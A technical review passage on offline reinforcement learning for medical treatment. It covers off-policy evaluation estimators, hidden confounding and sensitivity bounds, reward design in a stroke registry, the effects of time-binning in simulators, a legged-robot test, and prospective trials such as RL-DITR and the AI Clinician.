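| Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

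All three estimates favour the learned policy, but the WIS and FQE estimates for the clinicians' policy differ by 9.16 points, 14 times the largest estimated improvement. Because the clinicians' policy produced the records, every importance weight is 1 when WIS evaluates it, so WIS should return the average recorded reward. FQE's estimate is about twice as high. The two methods may use different scales or average over different patient states, which could explain the gap. Otherwise, FQE has a large bias, and the estimated improvement is credible only if that bias is almost the same for both policies.

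Every study could make this check, because the clinicians' value is the only value researchers can measure directly. Researchers can also check a policy on an external dataset, as *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* did by applying FQE to records from a second database. This can reveal dependence on one database, but not an error that FQE makes in both.

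### A policy designed to be evaluated

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed their whole procedure around these problems. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid from the body, and doctors differ on when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed oxygen. Lee and colleagues trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

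The policy decides once a day whether to give the drug. Because results can depend on how researchers divide the data, Lee and colleagues split the training years into training and validation sets in ten ways. They chose the settings, including the definition of the patient states, by performance across all ten. The policy defers to doctors in states where the choice seemed to make little difference.

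That deferral matters for the evaluation because the importance ratio is 1 wherever the policy copies the doctors' probabilities, so those decisions don't reduce the effective sample size. The final policy deferred in 36 of 60 states and recommended the doctors' more common choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended a diuretic, while doctors gave one about a third of the time. Its effective sample size was 3,168. Without deferral, no candidate policy had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set.

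On the 2019 patients, WIS estimated that the policy would reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, or about 35 fewer deaths in the whole test set. Among the 2,152 patients who passed through either of the two unusual states, the estimated reduction was from 3.8% to 2.2%, or about 34 fewer deaths. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from these patients, for whom the effective sample size is 550. Among 550 patients, there would be about 12 deaths at 2.2% mortality, compared with 21 at the doctors' rate of 3.8%.

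Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see whether they mattered. With a single data split and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'. This supports repeating the splits. However, the comparison somewhat favors the full procedure, because its result comes from one final policy while the others are each the worst of several policies.

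The other three estimators estimated similar improvements, and the estimated mortality under the doctors' policy matched the observed 6.2%. The study is among the more careful ones, and its main result is a specific question for a trial, namely whether patients in those two states should receive diuretics more often. Lee and colleagues describe retrospective evaluation as a preliminary step for finding policies worth testing prospectively.

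### What a confidence interval leaves out

Lee and colleagues calculated their intervals by *bootstrapping*. They drew patients from the test set with replacement, recalculated the estimate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95% interval for the reduction in mortality ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes zero. The one-sided test still gave $P = 0.03$ because it tests only for an improvement. For patients who passed through the two unusual states, the interval was 0.38 to 2.75 points.

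Such an interval describes how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of similar patients. It can misstate even that variation when few records count toward the estimate. If all four vasopressor patients improved, every resample that contains any of them gives a WIS estimate of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet with a uniform prior, the same four patients leave a 5% posterior probability that the true success rate is below 55%.

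A bootstrap interval also leaves out uncertainty about anything researchers don't recalculate in each resample. If they estimate only once how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, errors in those estimates don't widen the interval. If they used the same patients to choose the policy, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the policy may have looked good partly by chance. Resampling can't add treatments that nobody tried or causes that nobody recorded.

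The assumptions behind the estimator can matter more than the sampling error. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III to compare always giving sepsis patients intravenous (IV) treatment with never giving it, based on an organ failure score (lower is better). With an estimator labelled DRL, the 95% intervals were 63.8–68.8 for always treating and 62.4–71.9 for never treating, so the result didn't show which policy was better. With a second estimator, which allows for unrecorded actions, the intervals were 60.2–64.0 and 67.0–70.2, a clear advantage for treatment. Each interval depends on its estimator's assumptions and doesn't include the uncertainty about which estimator is right.

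The interval also applies only to patients like those in the test set. Lee and colleagues' 2019 patients already had a higher mortality than those from 2015–2018 (6.2% compared with 5.2%). A hospital that adopted the policy years later would treat different patients, possibly with new drugs and under new guidelines, and resampling the 2019 records cannot measure the effect of those changes.

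## Hidden causes and misleading outcomes in medical records

The methods described so far assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. This is rarely true in a hospital, because doctors also act on what they see at the bedside and what patients tell them, much of which is never recorded.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state. Half of them are severely ill, and doctors can see this, but it isn't in the records. A drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 50% to 60% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

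| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 400 | 360 |
| Severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

The drug helps both groups, and 77.5% of patients would survive if everyone received it, compared with 70% if nobody did. But a model that counts outcomes without data on severity predicts 67% survival with the drug and 82% without it.

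In causal notation, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ describes what followed treatment $a$ in the records, and $P(s' \mid s,\mathrm{do}(a))$ describes what would follow if everyone in state $s$ received it. If $u$ is the hidden severity,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u P(u \mid s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a,u), \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

The two differ only in the weight they give to severe cases, who make up 80% of the treated patients but 50% of all patients in this state. A planner needs the second, but counting transitions or training a network on them estimates the first. This distortion is called *confounding*. It can also make a useless drug look good, for instance if doctors give it only to patients strong enough to tolerate it.

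An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that 67% of treated patients survive and about 67% of the treated patients in held-out records do. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* makes the same point about heart pumps. Predicting an outcome accurately does not show that an action improves it. Doctors also change drugs, fluids and ventilation while they adjust a pump, and if the records omit those changes, a model may attribute their effects to the pump.

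### More records of the same kind

With a uniform prior, the 500 treated patients give a posterior mean of 0.669 and a standard deviation of 0.021. With 50,000 treated patients, the mean barely changes and the standard deviation falls to 0.002. The true value of 0.775 is about 5 standard deviations from the mean in the smaller dataset and 50 in the larger one.

Low epistemic uncertainty therefore offers no protection here, and a pessimistic planner would still withhold the drug. Off-policy evaluation also estimates 67% survival for a policy of treating everyone, whether it uses importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation or a doubly robust estimate. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, explain that neither the importance weights nor the outcome model can correct for a cause missing from the data.

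They also show how the error grows over a series of decisions. In their toy case, treatment has no effect, and a hidden coin flip determines whether the patient does well. Suppose doctors treat 59% of the time when the flip is favourable and 41% of the time when it isn't, independently at each step. After ten steps, 97% of the patients who were treated every time have done well, compared with 3% of those who were never treated. The true figure is 50% under either policy, so the treatment would look highly effective even with unlimited data.

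### Unrecorded causes and incomplete states

A hidden factor confounds a comparison of treatments only if it influences the choice of treatment as well as the outcome. Suppose a gene changes the response to a drug, but doctors don't know who carries it and nothing they act on is related to it. Carriers are then equally common among treated and untreated patients, so the recorded averages are correct for that decision. The patient's condition is *partially observable*, but a policy with memory can infer from early responses who is likely to carry the gene.

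*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) models confounding by splitting the state into an observed part $x$ and an unobserved part $u$. The doctors' policy can depend on both, while the new policy depends only on $x$. If the doctors had used only the recorded history, $u$ could still make outcomes hard to predict, but it would not bias a comparison that accounts for that whole history.

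Sometimes the information is in the records but researchers leave it out of the state. A doctor may raise a vasopressor dose because blood pressure has been falling for three hours, but the model's state contains only the current pressure. High doses then look harmful because they go to patients who are deteriorating. Researchers can fix this by adding the earlier readings, but a longer history cannot restore an observation that nobody recorded. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) warn in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* that policies with a memory are just as prone to hidden confounding. A long history can help them infer the hidden factor, but it also widens the gap between the situations in the data and those the new policy creates.

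### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

When staff stop trying to cure a dying patient, they reduce treatment. If the records don't clearly mark that decision, a learning algorithm may infer that the sickest patients need less treatment.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, American Medical Informatics Association symposium, November 2026) examines two sepsis models trained on MIMIC-III for this error. MedDT predicts treatment from the patient's history, including earlier treatments. HCT-RL combines a similar network with conservative Q-learning and weights based on how likely doctors were to give each treatment.

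Ren and Liao set lactate to 15 levels, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above, and recorded how the recommended treatment changed. Guidelines use high lactate as a reason to intensify treatment. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment to about 10% above its starting level. MedDT reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the reduction at the extreme values. They attribute this to patients with very high lactate who were moving to palliative care.

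The audit can reveal a recommendation that doctors would find alarming, even in a policy that closely matches their past decisions. But it shows only that HCT-RL's dose changes in the expected direction, not that the dose is right. Changing lactate alone, over the whole observation period, may also create patients unlike any in the records. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing the records that follow each move to palliative care and checking whether a retrained MedDT still cuts treatment.

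### Bounds under a stated amount of confounding

Since the records can't reveal how strong a hidden cause is, one response is to assume a limit and calculate every policy value consistent with it. Namkoong and colleagues limit how much the hidden factor can change the odds of one treatment over another:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\pi_\beta(a' \mid s,u)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u')\,/\,\pi_\beta(a' \mid s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

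At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) instead compares each patient's odds with the average odds in the same recorded state. In the drug example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe cases, 1 to 4 for mild ones and even overall. The true $\Gamma$ is therefore 16 when severe cases are compared with mild ones, and 4 when either group is compared with the average.

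On the second scale, assuming $\Gamma = 4$ means that any patient's true chance of treatment was between 20% and 80%, so each treated patient can stand for between 1.25 and 5 patients in the full group. Weighting the survivors as little as possible gives the lowest survival rate consistent with the records, and weighting them as much as possible gives the highest.

| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
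|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 58.8–72.5% | 77.5–85.0% |
| 4 | 41.9–79.4% | 55.0–88.8% |

At $\Gamma = 4$, the ranges contain the true values of 77.5% and 70%, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, the ranges are still separate, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. They begin to overlap at about 1.83, a threshold that researchers call the *design sensitivity*. A high threshold means that only strong confounding could overturn the conclusion, but someone still has to judge how strong the confounding is.

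When a hidden cause can affect every decision, the bounds soon become too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that it affects only one known decision. In their example, an undiagnosed heart condition may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later care follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In a sepsis simulator with at most five decisions and a true $\Gamma$ of 5, their method showed that early antibiotics were better until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6. A simpler bound, which reweights each result by the worst allowed factor, no longer showed this at 1.75. Their method still relies on importance weights, and beyond about ten steps the policies overlapped too little for reliable estimates.

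Kallus and Zhou allow hidden causes to affect every decision, but assume that earlier treatments don't change those causes. This could be true of wealth or a lasting preference for cautious treatment, but usually not of hidden severity in intensive care, which treatment is meant to change. Under their assumptions, the bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value in the range is possible given the data. Computing the bounds exactly is difficult even with a modest number of discrete states, and the demonstrations use small artificial problems.

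Clinicians can help choose $\Gamma$, and recorded variables offer a rough comparison. Pace and colleagues hid known variables from an intensive-care dataset and compared doctors' treatment probabilities across different values of each hidden variable. The largest ratio between these probabilities was 3.4 for an orthopaedic diagnosis and 48 for age, and the odds ratios would be at least as large. These maximums may come from a few unusual situations, but they suggest that a $\Gamma$ of 2 could be far too optimistic for an important hidden cause.

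### Uncertainty about which world produced the data

Pace and colleagues treat the problem as a third kind of uncertainty, which they call *delphic*. They define a compatible world $w$ as a full account of the hidden factor, the doctors' policy and the patients' responses that would produce the recorded data. The variance of an estimated value then splits as follows:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid w)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric and epistemic}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid w]\right)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

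In one world compatible with the drug example, there is no hidden severity and the drug lowers survival from 82% to 67%. In another, with the severe and mild cases described above, the drug raises survival from 70% to 77.5%. Both worlds produce the same table of treatments and outcomes. If they are equally plausible, the delphic standard deviation is about 5 points for giving the drug and 6 for withholding it, however many records there are.

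One method estimates the uncertainty from hidden causes by training several models, each with a different design or prior, to infer a hidden factor from a patient's record and use it to predict the doctors' choices and the outcome. The learner then subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance between the models' values. In a sepsis simulator where the data omitted diabetes, this variance did not shrink with more data and rose with the strength of confounding. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect diabetes confounded.

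They also tested the method on more than 33,000 intensive-care stays by deliberately hiding up to 14 variables during training. These are the estimated values of the resulting policies, where higher is better:

| Hidden variables | Copying doctors | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

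The penalty helped most when the hidden variables had strongly influenced treatment. The evaluation could use the variables hidden from the learner, so it corrected for the confounding that the researchers had added. It could not correct for causes missing from the original database, which are the ones a hospital would worry about.

The method also assumes that some of the trained models are close enough to the true world. If they all miss the real hidden cause, they may agree and give a false sense of safety, like the ensembles discussed earlier. A large disagreement also doesn't show which treatment is right. In the drug example, a planner that averaged the two worlds would still withhold the drug, and a penalty for uncertainty would hardly help because the uncertainty is similar for both choices.

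### Instruments and negative controls

An *instrument* is something that changes which treatment patients receive but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Suppose two hospitals admit the same mix of patients and differ only in how often they use the drug. The first gives it to 70% of patients and the second to 30%. If the extra patients treated are a typical mix, survival is 3 points higher in the first hospital. Dividing those 3 points by the 0.4 difference in treatment rates gives the true average benefit of 7.5 points, without any information about severity.

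Good instrumental variables are rare. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a 2026 study of a stroke registry, Kihun Rhee tried hospitals' anticoagulant prescribing rates as an instrument, using data from 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. These rates strongly predicted treatment, but in 10 of 28 checks, other characteristics also varied with the hospital's rate. Hospitals that prescribed anticoagulants more often may therefore have had different patients or provided different care, so Rhee rejected the resulting estimate.

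A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the suspected hidden cause can. For example, a drug given at noon can't change a lactate measurement taken at eight that morning. If treated patients had higher morning lactate than untreated patients in the same recorded state, the two groups already differed. Finding no difference doesn't rule out confounding, because the hidden cause may not affect the earlier lactate. The check also doesn't correct the estimate, although methods with stronger assumptions can sometimes use such measurements as proxies for the hidden cause.

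### When the reward reflects how ill patients were

Rhee's main analysis concerns a problem with the outcome itself, which Rhee calls *reward-embedded confounding*. Disability three months after a stroke depends partly on treatment but largely on how severe the stroke was. If doctors treat severe strokes differently, an imperfect value estimate can make the effect of severity look like an effect of treatment.

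The data come from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chooses among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The standard reward is based mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

Rhee tested five algorithm families and 14 reward designs, though not in every combination. In a first comparison on an earlier version of the dataset, none of the five families showed an improvement over doctors. The later tests used only conservative Q-learning. To remove baseline prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 features known without reference to treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than the prediction. These are the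 gains over doctors according to fitted Q-evaluation:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3 months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed from outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
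| Standard, 1 year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Prognosis removed, 1 year | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 here, so even the gain of 0.0101 is only about 6% of a point. This is clinically trivial despite the low $p$-value, and the adjusted results suggest that the gain may not be real.

The gain with the early-worsening penalty also passed a common check for hidden confounding, the *E-value*. This is the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded cause would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee calculated a high E-value of 18.37, but an E-value doesn't account for bias that comes through the reward. The figure is also uncertain, because calculating it required an unusual conversion and it rose as high as 302 under a different assumption about how many of the repeated estimates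 were independent.

#### Why the adjustment changes the result

If the calculations were exact, removing baseline prognosis from the reward could not change the comparison between policies. For a patient with a predicted Rankin score of 4, the adjustment adds 4/6 to the reward whichever policy chooses the treatment, so the difference between the policies stays the same.

The fall in the estimated gain must therefore have another cause. Fitted Q-evaluation may have attributed effects of severity to treatment, or the policies trained on the two rewards may differ because training was imperfect. The policy's state also contains only 421 features, fewer than the prognosis model uses. It omits stroke subtype, for example, which the prognosis model includes and which is related to the choice of treatment. Part of what Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding may therefore be ordinary confounding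 by variables left out of the state.

The three-month comparison isolates the effect of the prognosis adjustment less well, because the adjusted reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. But the gain also disappeared at one year, where the rewards differ mainly in the prognosis adjustment. When Rhee adjusted the three-month outcome but left the early-worsening penalty unadjusted, the estimate fell to −0.0065, with an interval entirely below zero. Because the estimate changes sign with the reward design, it is poor evidence for the policy, whatever the exact cause.

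#### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these findings into a checklist for studies that claim an improvement over doctors:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't interpret the learner's own values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the dataset.
3. Calculate an E-value for unrecorded causes, without treating a high one as sufficient.
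4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and evaluate again.
5. Check the result with causal methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether results for subgroups are stable, and treat them as hypotheses for a trial.

The 5- to 131-fold gap mentioned earlier, between the learner's own values and the fitted estimates, comes from about 450 of Rhee's training runs. The effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 patients, which was too small for importance sampling. For the fifth step, Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without statins, which lower cholesterol. The apparent benefit of statins shrank by 75% after the prognosis adjustment, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients for whom both choices were reasonably likely. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by blocked vessels for any of the treatments compared.

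The checklist is useful mainly because it can expose a fragile claim before anyone plans a trial. Its thresholds have little support, because they come from one author's experience with one national registry and nobody has validated them elsewhere. Rhee works for JLK, a medical AI company. The dataset is an odd test of sequential decision-making, because 98.3% of the state features barely changed between the two decisions. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, so there was little room for improvement.

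The adjustment may also remove some of a treatment's real effect. If baseline features predict who gets a drug, a model that predicts outcomes from those features can attribute part of the drug's benefit to them. When Rhee added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes, the adjustment reduced them by about a quarter, and a theoretical calculation gave a loss of up to 27%. When prognosis is removed from the final outcome, correcting for a 27% loss raises the estimate from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still not statistically significant. But that correction assumes treatment helps everyone equally, and the loss could be greater if treatment mainly helps patients with particular baseline features.

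## Tests on simulated patients, real patients and machines

A useless policy can look better than doctors in a retrospective analysis if the data don't record how ill patients were or the reward is badly chosen, so the policy eventually has to be tested by running it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policy prospectively on people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

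Researchers can measure a policy's true value in a simulator, but only for the simulated body. Tests on machines add real physics and sensors. Only a patient trial with a fair comparison can show that a policy improves health.

### A simulated trial of time steps

Of the 50 studies, 43 sorted irregular hospital records into equal blocks of time. To see how this affects the data, the researchers examined MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. The median delay was 14 minutes when staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading and 8 minutes when they lowered it after a low one.

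Suppose a patient's glucose reading is high at 10:20 and a doctor raises the insulin dose at 10:34. Sun and Tang pair the treatment in each block of time with the measurements from the block before. With one-hour blocks, this pairing would make the increase appear to respond to the readings from 9:00 to 10:00, and the high reading at 10:20 appear to follow the increase. An algorithm trained on this data could infer that insulin raises glucose.

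Sorting the records into time blocks reversed more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more. Arithmetic gives a similar figure. If the first event is equally likely to fall anywhere in a block, an event 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour block 77% of the time and the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Averaging within blocks also hid many dangerously high and low readings.

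The researchers then tested the effect on treatment in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They used 30 virtual patients, 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. The policy sets the insulin infusion rate for 48 hours, and each decision stays in force for a random time between 10 minutes and 2 hours. A partly trained reinforcement learning agent played the competent but imperfect clinician and generated 10 million transitions. The researchers prepared three kinds of dataset from them:

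- **Unprocessed** data keep the real intervals between decisions.
- **Interpolated** data treat an infusion that ran unchanged for an hour as six separate ten-minute decisions.
- **Binned** data average everything over two or four hours.

With unprocessed data, the learner has to allow for the varying intervals. If the next decision comes $\Delta t$ steps later and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in between, the target is

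$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of the next state is weighted by 0.99 if that state comes ten minutes later and by 0.89 if it comes two hours later. A decision problem with variable intervals between decisions is called a *semi-Markov* decision process.

The researchers trained three algorithms 50 times each on every version of the data and ran the resulting policies in the simulator. The algorithms were plain copying, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. With unprocessed data, both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. Policies trained on interpolated data were worse, and those trained on two-hour blocks were worse still. Every algorithm trained on four-hour blocks, the usual choice in sepsis research, did worse than the simulated clinician and up to 60% worse than with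 unprocessed data. Results were very similar in LavaGap, a small grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this problem. The researchers tested it only in the diabetes simulator, where it was reasonably accurate for policies trained on unprocessed or interpolated data. For policies trained on binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Starting the evaluation from the conditions of patients who were not in the policies' training data didn't help, because the evaluation model had also learned from binned records.

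Reversed cause and effect can't be the whole explanation, because policies trained on interpolated data, which keep events in their true order, also lost performance. These policies learn to choose doses as if they could correct them ten minutes later, but in use they may have to wait two hours. They also did worse than expected when they could decide every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that splitting one decision into twelve gives the policy more chances to drift into unfamiliar states.

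The loss may be larger or smaller in hospitals, because the simulated intervals were random, whereas nurses return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Nobody tested the four-hour policies with decisions actually made every four hours, so they might do better on a ward that keeps to that schedule. The trial also left out model-based methods, but a dynamics model fitted to the reversed insulin records, which came from real patients, could learn the same false effect.

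### EpiCare

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates longer courses of treatment, where a doctor tries one therapy after another until the patient recovers. It generates invented diseases with hidden states. A treatment that cures patients in one state may do little in another, and the learner sees only symptoms, which overlap between states. The tests used eight such diseases with 16 treatments each. The "standard care" policy is given how well each treatment works on average, but not which hidden state a patient is in.

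The training data imitated a trial that randomises patients repeatedly during treatment. With 131,072 simulated patients per disease, four of the six reinforcement learning methods beat standard care, and conservative Q-learning did best. Three of the four also caused fewer adverse events. An ordinary deep Q-network needed the least data to beat standard care, at 2,048 patients. The largest real trial of this type had 2,876. With fewer than 256 patients, the same method did worse than choosing treatments at random.

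Hargrave and colleagues then compared five off-policy estimates with the policies' true values. Two are *per-decision* versions of importance sampling, which weight each reward only by the decisions made before it. Another is a regression model that predicts returns. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for four of the learning methods. For scale, in one of the diseases, a policy that copied the trial's treatment choices scored 24 and conservative Q-learning scored 79.

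| Estimator | Copying | Implicit Q-learning | Deep Q-network | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 2.3 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Regression model | 12.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The estimates were accurate for policies that copied the data, where there is little to find out, and mostly poor for policies that departed from it. These errors occurred despite two advantages that hospital records lack. The test set had another 131,072 patients, and treatments in the simulated trial didn't depend on the hidden state, so there was no hidden confounding. However, Hargrave and colleagues didn't test fitted Q-evaluation, which gave the best rankings in Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulator, so their results aren't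 evidence against it.

For one disease, a further test replaced the randomised data with records of standard care, which make up most hospital datasets. The score for conservative Q-learning fell from 79 to 54, and the deep Q-network's fell from 77 to −60. The score for copying the recorded treatment rose from 24 to 42, because standard care treats patients better than a randomised trial does. However, records of standard care contain less variety in treatment for a learner to compare.

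All eight diseases are fictional and share the same general settings, such as the number of treatments. Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder, which is plausible but is still a judgement. A good result in one simulator may not hold in another. In *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) built four simulated tasks covering cancer, sepsis and diabetes, and found that common algorithms performed inconsistently under clinical variation.

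### A robot trained on recorded data

Robots let researchers test an offline policy in the physical world without endangering patients. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) mainly uses ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its dynamics model takes in the last 32 sensor readings (0.64 seconds) and simulates further ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. The model has a shared recurrent network that feeds five output networks. The variance between the five networks' predictions sets a penalty on the reward, as in MOPO.

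In the forecasts that Li and colleagues plotted, this variance rose along with the true prediction error. That is more encouraging than the result from Berger and colleagues' latent model, where disagreement stayed low while errors grew. But the five outputs share a network, so they could all make the same mistakes.

The result depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but in tests outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. A weight of 1 worked well, but as on the benchmarks, finding it required running the policies.

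Li and colleagues compared their method with others in simulation, using a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. The penalty helped most with walking, where policies trained without it tended to fall or collide. For the hardware test, they collected 180,000 transitions by having an existing walking policy follow random speed commands inside a safety boundary for about an hour. They then trained a new policy on this data and ran it on the robot.

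The evidence for the hardware result is a video, which shows that a policy learned this way can walk, but not how reliably or whether it walks better than the policy that collected the data. The paper says that the method needs no physics simulator, but its appendix reports that the real data alone were not enough for fully stable learning, partly because they lacked a record of when the feet touched the ground. Adding simulated data made the policies more stable.

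Industry has gone further. The combustion policy of Zhan and colleagues has already run in coal-fired power stations. Machines have several advantages over patients as test subjects:

- **Fast feedback.** The robot makes 50 decisions a second, and a fall is obvious at once. Its hour of walking produced almost as many transitions as all the hospital stays behind ICU-Sepsis, where the outcome was survival at 90 days.
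- **Known limits.** Engineers can draw a boundary around the robot and switch it off. Doctors often don't know how much of a drug a particular patient will tolerate.
- **Repeatable trials.** The same robot can start from the same position under two different policies. A patient can't go through the same illness twice, so a fair comparison needs many people.

### Prospective evidence in patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a learned patient model in treating hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin doses. They built it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai, dividing each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. The patient model predicts how glucose will respond to insulin. The policy learns partly from simulated treatment on this model and partly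 by copying doctors' doses, which keeps its recommendations within the range doctors use.

The patient model's average error was 2.1 mmol/L on one test set and 2.3 mmol/L on an external one, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). A dosing policy can work despite errors of this size if doctors measure glucose several times a day and correct the dose.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in stages. In a comparison on 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. In a bedside study of 20 patients, specialists rated the system's plans and chose whether to use them. On a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the plans. Both studies measured agreement with doctors, so neither could show that patients did better.

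In the final-stage trial, 16 patients received insulin under the system's guidance for five days. Physicians could reject its advice but followed 90.2% of it. The main endpoint, average daily blood glucose, fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, time below it stayed at about 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

Blood glucose is a measure of health, although an indirect one, so this is stronger evidence than agreement with experts. But the trial had no control group. It compared the patients' last day with their first, and they had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, so most would probably have improved under any competent insulin treatment. The safety result is also weak because the trial was small. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true risk per patient could still be as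 high as 17% (one-sided 95% limit). Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for larger studies.

#### The AI Clinician at the bedside

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system with the disputed retrospective results, has also moved into hospitals. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* sets out a prospective observational study in four intensive-care units in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. It aimed to confirm that the software works reliably on live records. The measures include usability and the doses clinicians chose.

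The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* calls this "shadow mode", in which the clinicians on duty don't see the recommendations. It also mentions a later stage that would display the recommendations to see whether clinicians find the tool acceptable. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry for the follow-up study, the first study showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. The follow-up would run the system in real time on bedside computers.

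Shadow mode compares the system's doses with the doctors' doses for the same patients. This can reveal software faults and alarming recommendations, but it can't show an effect on survival because staff don't act on the system's advice.

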